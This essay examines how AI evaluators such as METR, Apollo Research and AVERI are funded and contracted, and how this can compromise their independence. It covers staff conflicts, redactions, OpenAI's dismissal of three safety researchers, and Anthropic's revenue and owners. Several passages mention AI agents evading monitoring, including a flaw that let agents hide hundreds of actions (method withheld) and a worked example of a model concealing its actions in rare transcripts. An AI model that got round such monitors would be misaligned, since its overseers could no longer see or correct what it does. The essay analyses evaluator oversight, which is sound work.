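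Some gifts are hard to trace to a named donor. In *Why donate?*, METR recommends giving through every.org, an online platform that passes on donations in unrestricted batches. A list of immediate payers might therefore name every.org rather than the individual donors. Several of METR's other supporters, including Longview Philanthropy and the Audacious Project, also pool money from many people.

METR now refuses gifts from developers' employees and gifts made at their direction, but its policy used to be looser. Its founder said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Transluce, which got 38% of its 2025 revenue from developers' employees, could have met that limit. METR's short statement of the current rule does not mention former employees, who may still own a lot of shares. However,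 METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its assessments of companies.

The 2024 figures date from when METR was much smaller. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is more than five times its 2024 revenue, but commitments are not yet income. To work out each donor's yearly share, a reader would need to know how many years the total covers, what conditions apply and how much each donor promised. A charity can file its return up to ten and a half months after its financial year ends, so METR's return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

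METR's 2024 return also shows net assets of $5.4 million at the end of the year, against yearly spending of $8.2 million. If METR was free to spend all of those assets, it could have operated for about eight months with no income. An evaluator with reserves can afford to lose a payer, so a mandate might reasonably require evaluators to disclose their reserves as well.

### Apollo Research

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients to pay fair market value, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

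There is a good case for this policy, since an evaluator that works for free has to get its money elsewhere. It also means that developers' fees probably matter more to Apollo than to METR.

Apollo relied on philanthropy when it started. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (now Meta) and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Full look-through, which traces money to its original source, could therefore attribute part of the grant to Meta and part to Anthropic, though neither company had any say in it.

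By December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was expanding its partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting others with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still looking for recurring donations of at least $1 million, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

During this period another charity, Rethink Priorities, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and managed money on Apollo's behalf. One donor's 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, lists Rethink Priorities as the recipient of a grant meant for Apollo. Anyone adding up Apollo's income from such returns would have to know to look under the sponsor's name.

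In January 2026 Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) named the ten investors in its first funding round but did not give the amount raised or the size of their stakes. It said philanthropy would continue to pay for some of its research and governance. Public benefit corporations do not file Form 990, so the change removed one source of public information just as Apollo's business was growing.

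The new company is also developing software to monitor AI agents, and its first target customers include companies that build advanced agents. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo evaluated its models. Apollo's 2025 policy rules out separate grants and investments from such a developer but does not mention product sales. Neither the policy nor the 2026 announcement gives the amount Apollo receives from any developer. A filing that divided income by payer and type would show whether a developer buys Apollo's software and how much it pays Apollo in total. This information matters more now that Apollo has begun its pilot with OpenAI.

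### AVERI and Vals AI

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Kahn reported that it had, by its own account, raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. If AVERI uses the calendar year, its 2026 tax return is not due until May 2027, so outsiders can't yet check the $7.5 million against it.

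AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Kahn does not say how much each gave. AVERI does not conduct audits, so a developer cannot put pressure on it by withholding audit work. But it is trying to shape the standards that auditors will follow, and two of its funders have an interest in those standards. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, once hoped to become a certifier, and the AI Underwriting Company sells AI insurance and is writing standards that auditors could check compliance with. A disclosure rule that covered only ties to developers would not reveal either funder's interest.

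Vals AI, which ranks models on tasks from fields such as law and finance, is a private for-profit company. It files no Form 990, and American law generally does not require private companies to publish accounts. A company that raises money from private investors often has to file a short notice with the SEC, which gives the amount raised but not the names of investors or customers. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate client concentration or look-through for Vals AI from compulsory filings, and depend on what the company chooses to publish. The same is usually true of other for-profit evaluators without listed shares.

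### Pooling the money

Even if every evaluator published all these figures, the hypothetical evaluator would still take $3 million from A and want it again next year. Disclosure reveals that incentive but does not remove it. In Gujarat, auditors filed false readings even though everyone knew who paid them. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, in addition to disclosure.

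*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. On the paper's figures, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, and even the low end is more than METR spent in 2024.

The fund would start through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and an independent nonprofit would run it. It might be quick to set up, but because it is voluntary, a developer could leave after a bad finding. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and so could pay less than the cloud companies that serve them.

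A compulsory fund would avoid the first problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, take the PCAOB as one model, since American law requires companies to pay for its work. Their system would have these steps:

1. Companies pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they need.
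2. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run.
3. A committee checks each bid for skill and security before it compares prices.
4. The fund pays the chosen evaluator as it reaches agreed milestones, whatever it finds.

The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or support AI evaluation, so they might gain from such a fund.

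Kalkar and colleagues are less keen on relying on a company's goodwill. Their example is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it initially put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board can continue only if Meta keeps adding money.

Even compulsory pooling makes evaluators depend on whoever runs the fund. An evaluator that got 90% of its income from the fund would have a strong reason to please the administrator, and a timid or politically controlled administrator could weaken every evaluation at once.

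Look-through would also be misleading if A's $3 million reached the hypothetical evaluator through a compulsory pool. Direct concentration would fall from 40% to 10%, but tracing the money back to A would still give a figure of up to 80%, even though A could no longer withdraw the $3 million or decide who received it.

### Letting someone else choose

A third party can choose the evaluator even if the developer pays. Kalkar and colleagues describe how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. This arrangement needs no central fund and stops the developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator. But a developer that pays the evaluator directly could still dispute the bill or delay payment.

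The main drawback of assigning evaluators is that the one chosen may not suit the job. Few groups can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and fewer still can study whether it hides its intentions. A newly assigned group might also need weeks to understand systems that its predecessor already knew. Kalkar and colleagues would match evaluators to jobs by expertise and let a developer object only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. But the field is so small that every qualified group might already have some tie to the developer.

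### Government evaluators

Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run on taxpayers' money, so they do not need developers' fees. But they compete for staff with companies that pay much more, and a new government can cut their budgets. Ministers may also want the national AI industry to grow, which gives them a reason to dislike negative findings.

A government evaluator could charge developers, as the FDA has since 1992 charged drug companies for reviewing their products. But Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. Companies therefore get a regular say in how the FDA works, even though none of them can choose who reviews its drug.

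Governments also fund private evaluators. METR has received money from the AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. An evaluator's filing should list government payments alongside its other income, since a group that depended on government contracts might hesitate to criticise a government's own use of AI.

### Insurers who bear the loss

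The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as the alternative to developer-paid verifiers. Insurers would have their own reason to want an honest evaluation, because they would have to pay for accidents with their own capital and could lose far more than a client's fees if they underestimated a danger.

This should work best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. Every policy has a maximum payout. If the maximum is $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion accident, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the other $99 billion in damage. Insurers also have little past data for pricing rare AI disasters, so one competing for business could accept weak safeguards for years before a claim exposed the mistake.

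Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They think insurance would encourage rigorous evaluation only if liability laws clearly made developers pay for the harm they caused. If a victim could not prove which model caused the harm, for example, the insurer might owe nothing and have little reason to evaluate models closely.

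### Whether only developers can afford it

Supporters of fees reply that developers may be the only large enough source of money. Apollo made a similar argument when it became a company. It expected demand for its work to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Its earlier trouble finding large regular donations supports this argument, as does AVERI's launch with only 58% of the money it wanted. METR's $71 million is evidence against it, though few evaluators are as well known.

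Donations may also become less independent of developers over time. If shares in AI companies keep rising, those companies' founders, staff and early investors will probably provide more of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. An evaluator that refused all fees could then have a low client concentration but a very high look-through figure.

The argument about scale supports using developers' money, but not letting developers choose who receives it. A compulsory levy would raise money from the same companies, though it would need legislation, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their system relies on do not exist yet. To set a sensible levy, a legislature would need to know what evaluators now receive, from whom and for what work, and at present it could only guess.

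## Evaluators' staff and contracts

Readers need information about an evaluator's staff and contract as well as its income. METR charged no fee for evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, but METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its report that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. An income table would not show these terms, or whether the people who wrote a report owned shares in the developer or hoped to work there.

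### What staff should disclose

To judge the people behind a report, an outsider would need to know:

- their shares and options in any frontier developer, including those they cannot yet sell and those they sold in the last two years;
- their jobs at developers in the last five years, and any job talks or offers during the evaluation;
- their advisory posts, board seats and consulting work, paid or unpaid;
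- whether a partner, parent, child or sibling works for a developer or has a large stake in one;
- what each person did, including who designed the tests, who wrote the conclusions and who could overrule them.

A filing should list options separately from shares because bad news can reduce the value of options by a much larger percentage. Suppose a researcher has options to buy 2,000 shares at $250 each, and the shares are worth $300. Exercising the options would yield a profit of $100,000. If a bad evaluation cut the share price by 10%, to $270, that profit would fall by 60%, to $40,000.

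Discussions about a future job are harder to disclose, since candidates usually want to keep them secret from their current employer. An evaluator could require staff to disclose them internally at once, and could update the published list for a year after each evaluation report. Readers would at least learn if the lead author joined the developer three months after the report. The FDA's rules on clinical investigators also cover the year after a study ends.

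### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

Strict bans are a problem because the field is so small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). People also move between evaluators and developers in both directions. When Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute. Both later joined OpenAI. Former employees of a developer may be the best people to examine it, because they know what records it keeps and which of its tests the staff distrust.

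An evaluator might have 12 specialists, of whom five used to work for Developer A, three of them within the past year, and two others used to work for Developer B. A rule barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave five people to evaluate A. Barring only A's former employees would leave seven, and barring only those who had worked for A within the past year would leave nine.

Recusal, which means keeping a person with a conflict of interest off a particular evaluation, is the least burdensome remedy. It suits conflicts that come from family ties or recent jobs, but it works badly for an evaluator's leaders. A founder who approves every report cannot easily step aside, and junior staff may guess what the founder would like them to find.

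Selling the shares (divestment) ends a financial interest completely. But private developers usually restrict when their shareholders can sell and to whom, so a new recruit might have to wait many months. A blind trust would not help much in the meantime, because the recruit would know that the trustee could not sell the shares either.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If people must wait before evaluating a former employer, the evaluator loses some of their expertise, and more than an accounting firm would, because knowledge of a developer's systems goes out of date quickly. A wait before joining a developer removes the temptation to impress a future employer. However, California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so an evaluator there probably could not impose this second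 wait on its own. A statute could, but California's AB 1405 only bars auditors from pursuing such jobs during the audit.

A sensible rule might bar everyone working on an evaluation from owning shares in the developer. It might also require recusal for anyone who has close family ties to the developer or worked there in the past year, with a longer waiting period for the people who sign the report. The rule should allow exceptions when nobody else has the skills, provided that the evaluator publishes each exception and the reason for it.

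### Who chooses the evaluator and the scope

A developer can influence a report by choosing who does the evaluation. Suppose five honest groups look at the same evidence and estimate the chance of a model evading its safeguards at 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11%. If the developer hires the most reassuring group, readers see an honest estimate of 2%, although the average is 6%. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter that, according to Jefferson Public Radio, urged developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several groups would make a lenient choice easier to spot.

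*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published by METR, marks which of METR's evaluations involved the developer. Of 15 entries dated from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

The developer may also choose among the evaluator's staff. OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends, checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to worry about ties to its rivals, but the public is more concerned about ties to OpenAI. OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a persistent critic, and nobody outside the two organizations would know unless Transluce reported the rejection.

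A narrow scope can mislead readers even if the evaluator is free to work as it likes. OpenAI describes independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it is examining at OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. thezvi adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. If METR finds nothing alarming in that run, readers could mistake the result for a judgement on all of OpenAI's models unless they know what METR asked to examine.

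### Access and time

Time limits how much evidence an evaluator can examine. Suppose a model tries to hide what it is doing in one of every 10,000 transcripts of its work. An evaluator that reads 5,000 random transcripts has a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one attempt. It would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The evaluator could truthfully report finding no attempts after reading either number, but the report would be much weaker evidence after 5,000 transcripts.

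The METR report on GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly clear about access. According to the report, METR used the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all through a remote connection, and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire. Readers could therefore tell that METR had tested the model from outside the company and supplemented its tests with OpenAI's own statements. The report did not mention staff interviews.

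Interviews matter because employees know about problems an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

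Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

METR has far broader access at Anthropic, but Reuters reported that it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The day before Anthropic announced those terms, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A report should state whether interviews were private, because employees may leave out a lot if a manager is listening.

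### Who can edit or block the report

A developer with the right to approve an evaluator's reports may influence them without ever rejecting one. If the developer's lawyers object to a sentence two days before a model's release, the evaluator may soften it to avoid a delay. The evaluator may also write a milder first draft, which leaves no edit to find.

Both companies' public positions on this changed during 2026. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI had said that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. By October 2026, according to an opinion column in Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI had called for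 editorial independence.

Reuters reported that month that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic had since become more open. The terms announced afterwards let METR publicly dispute any redaction Anthropic requires, which supports the source's claim, but SecureBio still needs permission to publish.

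OpenAI's terms also became less restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. Under the November agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may also tell readers if the restrictions affected their conclusions.

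A developer needs some chance to comment on an evaluator's draft, since outsiders make mistakes about complicated systems. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. The evaluator could keep the draft it sent to the developer and record each change, so that a regulator could later tell a corrected number from a softened conclusion.

### Secrecy, criticism and early endings

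Unlike a confidentiality clause, which restricts what an evaluator can reveal, a non-disparagement clause restricts what it can say even about public facts. An evaluator bound by a non-disparagement clause could publish its test scores but not call them alarming. Staff can also be bound by clauses they signed in earlier jobs. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. It dropped the practice after press reports and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. An evaluator should therefore check its own contract and ask recruits what they have signed.

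The length of a confidentiality duty also matters. If the duty has no end date, an evaluator that finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards might be unable to tell anyone, even after the weakness has caused harm. The contract should at least allow the evaluator to report serious dangers to a regulator.

A developer with the right to end contracts early could start four evaluations and cancel the one that is going badly, so that the public sees only three good reports. Announcing an evaluation before it starts helps in the same way as registering a clinical trial. Apollo has promised two reports, and Transluce has said that its six weeks begin in early December, so outsiders will notice if either publishes nothing. But the terms Transluce listed do not include the grounds on which OpenAI or Transluce could end the pilot.

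### Wording that would let readers check

Few people would study a full contract, and parts of it may have to stay secret. Each report would therefore give readers the main facts in a set of compulsory sentences, with bracketed details for the evaluator to fill in.

| Clause | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | "The developer chose us. It says it approached [number] other groups. It rejected [number] of the staff we proposed, for these reasons: […]." |
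| Scope | "We asked to examine […]. The developer agreed to […] and gave this reason for the difference: […]." |
| Access and time | "We had [number] working days and read [number] of [number] relevant transcripts. The developer refused these requests: […]. Managers attended [number] of our [number] interviews." |
| Publication | "The developer saw a draft on [date] and asked for [number] changes. We made [number]. It [could / could not] block publication." |
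| Confidentiality and criticism | "Our duty of confidentiality ends on [date]. These agreements limit what we or our staff may say about the developer: […]." |
| Early ending | "The contract ran from [date] to [date], as planned. The developer could have ended it early on these grounds: […]." |

The sentences about the contract would need to be compulsory, because an evaluator with a restrictive contract would otherwise omit the awkward ones. The contract would also have to permit them, because a confidentiality clause that covered the contract itself could stop an evaluator from telling readers that the clause existed.

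### How often reports include this information

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for such details. They drew on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, then scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside groups published between 2023 and early 2025. For each field, a report scored 0 if it left the field out, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it gave full information.

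| Proposed field | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The test procedures and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
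| Review | Independent checks, contact details and corrections | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports, all written by developers, gave any details of the auditors' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those mostly described the terms for people who took the tests to provide a human comparison. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on integrity. Only seven of the 20 reports specified the auditors' access and resources, and none got full marks for it. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background.

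These scores are rough, and an evaluator may have published its terms outside the report, but the omissions are too common to result from the scoring alone. The rules that reports follow may partly explain them. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight called for information about integrity and only two for information about access.

METR's later note on GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked above every outside report in the sample on integrity, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. But both evaluators chose to be open, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the field.

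Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports could protect auditors' privacy by summarizing their backgrounds as a group, without names. This would work for a large firm, but in a team of six, a phrase such as "one former member of OpenAI's alignment group" might identify the person. It seems fairer to name the people who sign the report, summarize the others as a group and give the full list to a regulator.

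### The dismissals at OpenAI

Disclosure rules for evaluators do not cover the developers' employees who talk to them. That became a serious problem around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

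The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had brought in to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

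Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

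Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

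Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its case, so its silence does not show that it has no case. The accounts are also partly compatible, since Korbak could have had a duty to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, its staff may now tell evaluators less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In a letter, the three asked OpenAI's leadership to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. The three also criticised the new arrangements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

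With clear written rules, employees would know which channels were safe, and a company that dismissed someone for breaking a rule could cite that rule. The evaluator could then publish the rules alongside the number of employees who declined to talk, though employees may decline for many reasons besides fear.

### The security case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some of an evaluator's evidence secret. In their monitoring study, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Publishing the method before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have been reckless. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

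Sharing information with evaluators also carries a commercial risk. Anthropic keeps details of computing power and training private partly because they are commercially sensitive, and its staff may not share model architecture with METR because of the risk of leaks. Companies also worry that an evaluator's employees could take secrets to a rival. That worry seems reasonable in such a small field, where people change jobs often.

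Evaluators can reduce these risks. In the monitoring study, both researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the company's premises. METR says its own protections include limits on which devices can connect to its systems and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study (METR, 2026). A small nonprofit is still probably easier to break into than a company with a large security department, so some evidence should stay with the developer.

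An evaluator can still state in its report that something is missing. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what it had removed. METR's Lucas Sato listed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report sent to OpenAI. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. His answer contained nothing that would help an attacker or a competitor.

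A mandate could require every report to include a similar list, giving the reason for each redaction, who asked for it, whether the evaluator agreed and how it affected the conclusions. An entry might read: "We withheld two pages on a way to evade monitoring because the developer asked us to wait until it fixes the flaw. We agree with this redaction. Readers cannot check our second conclusion without those pages."

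Sometimes even that would reveal too much. If a developer had only one monitoring system, an attacker could learn from the entry that the system had an unfixed flaw. The public version could then contain only the word "security" and a date for reconsidering the redaction, while a regulator received the full entry. The Financial Express column suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. That would stop the developer from calling an embarrassing finding a security risk, but the reviewer would need access to the same secrets as the evaluator and have to disclose the same ties.

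## Developers' income and owners

An honest evaluation does little good if the developer feels unable to act on it. Suppose an evaluator finds a problem that would take three months to fix. A large customer may be waiting for the model, an investor may have tied its next payment to revenue, and suppliers will expect payment whether or not the model goes on sale. Any of them could press the developer's executives to release the model anyway, or to relax a rule on how customers may use it.

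This is a hypothesis, and outsiders have few ways to test it. The best-known example involves a buyer, the US Defense Department, which demanded in early 2026 that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. People know about this dispute because Anthropic refused and both sides went public, but if a developer gave in privately, outsiders might never find out.

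On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. To check such a promise, outsiders would need to know who can apply pressure and when the company changed its rules. There are too few frontier developers to draw strong statistical conclusions, so most of the evidence would come from individual cases. If a developer relaxed a usage rule for a customer that provided 0.1% of its revenue, financial dependence would be an unlikely explanation. If the customer provided 20% and renewed its contract the same week, outsiders would have reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

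### The figures needed

An outsider who wanted to look for such cases would need:

- revenue by type of customer and by sales channel, and from each customer above a set share, say 5%;
- every government contract for defence, intelligence or policing, whatever its size;
- revenue from investors and from companies they control;
- credit from suppliers, and commitments to buy from them, with the dates when payments fall due;
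- the terms of large debts, including anything that lets a lender raise the interest rate or demand early repayment;
- large owners, with their votes, vetoes and rights to choose directors, and any conditions on money they have promised.

Government contracts need a separate rule because their share of a developer's revenue can understate the government's power over it. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million would be 0.6% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. But a government can investigate a developer, regulate it or scare away its other customers.

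### What listed companies must report

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to report some of this information.

| Subject | What the company must report | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | Revenue from each customer that provides 10% or more of the total | The customer's name, under the accounting rules |
| Related-party transactions | Dealings above $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, holder of over 5% of a class of voting shares, or close relative of one has a material interest | Most dealings with investors who have no votes |
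| Major shareholders | Anyone who owns over 5% of a class of voting shares | Owners of non-voting shares |
| Material contracts | The text of important contracts outside its ordinary business, and of ordinary ones it substantially depends on | Terms that it keeps private and considers immaterial |

The customer rule treats the whole federal government as one customer, so many small contracts can together reach 10%. The rules on related parties and shareholders are less suited to AI because they depend heavily on voting power. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic through non-voting shares. Anthropic disclosed their stakes anyway, but a mandate that copied these rules might not cover a future investor with a similar stake.

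A private company does not have to publish any of the information in the table, and the ownership filings in Illinois and New York will cover only its large owners.

### Anthropic's accounts

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Anthropic is the first standalone frontier developer to list its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It filed the first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

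Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A registration statement must include audited accounts for full years, so these are the most reliable figures available for any standalone developer. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Auditors normally review interim figures like this one without fully auditing them.

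Press reports often use a third measure, annualised or "run-rate" revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. At the end of October this came to about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion by four gives only $67.8 billion. Both figures can be correct for a growing company, but a customer that paid $5 billion a year would provide 6% of the first and 7% of the second. A mandate should therefore use reported revenue to calculate customers' shares.

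Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that Anthropic did not name them.

However, these figures count whoever uses Claude as the customer, even if they buy it through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude on their own platforms, bill the users, keep a fee and pass on the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these three companies, up from 11% in 2023. At least one of them must therefore have handled 16% or more. A cloud company that stopped promoting Claude could do more damage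 than any of Anthropic's customers, but it would not appear in the customer figures.

Anthropic counts users' full payments as revenue and treats the cloud companies' fees as a cost. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, cites a Reuters estimate that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in these fees in 2025. Deducting them would have cut its revenue that year by about 8%. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules call for this method because the company sets the prices and provides the service. A filing that showed revenue by channel, before and after fees, would let readers use either method.

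### Amazon as investor, supplier and reseller

Critics call some AI finance circular because the companies that invest in a developer also get money back from it. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a well-documented example. Hindustan Times, citing the prospectus, reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion since 2023 and may invest up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, more than three times the total Amazon has invested and may still invest.

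NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion, with another $20 billion to come. Both versions total $33 billion, so the difference is probably the $5 billion from Amazon that Anthropic (2026) included in its May funding round. NDTV Profit adds that Amazon will release the remaining $15 billion in three parts as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. If Anthropic spends less than it promised on cloud services, it must pay Amazon the difference.

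Amazon also resells Claude and offers its own competing models. The prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they might favour their own AI. It also says that moving work to other suppliers would be costly and slow.

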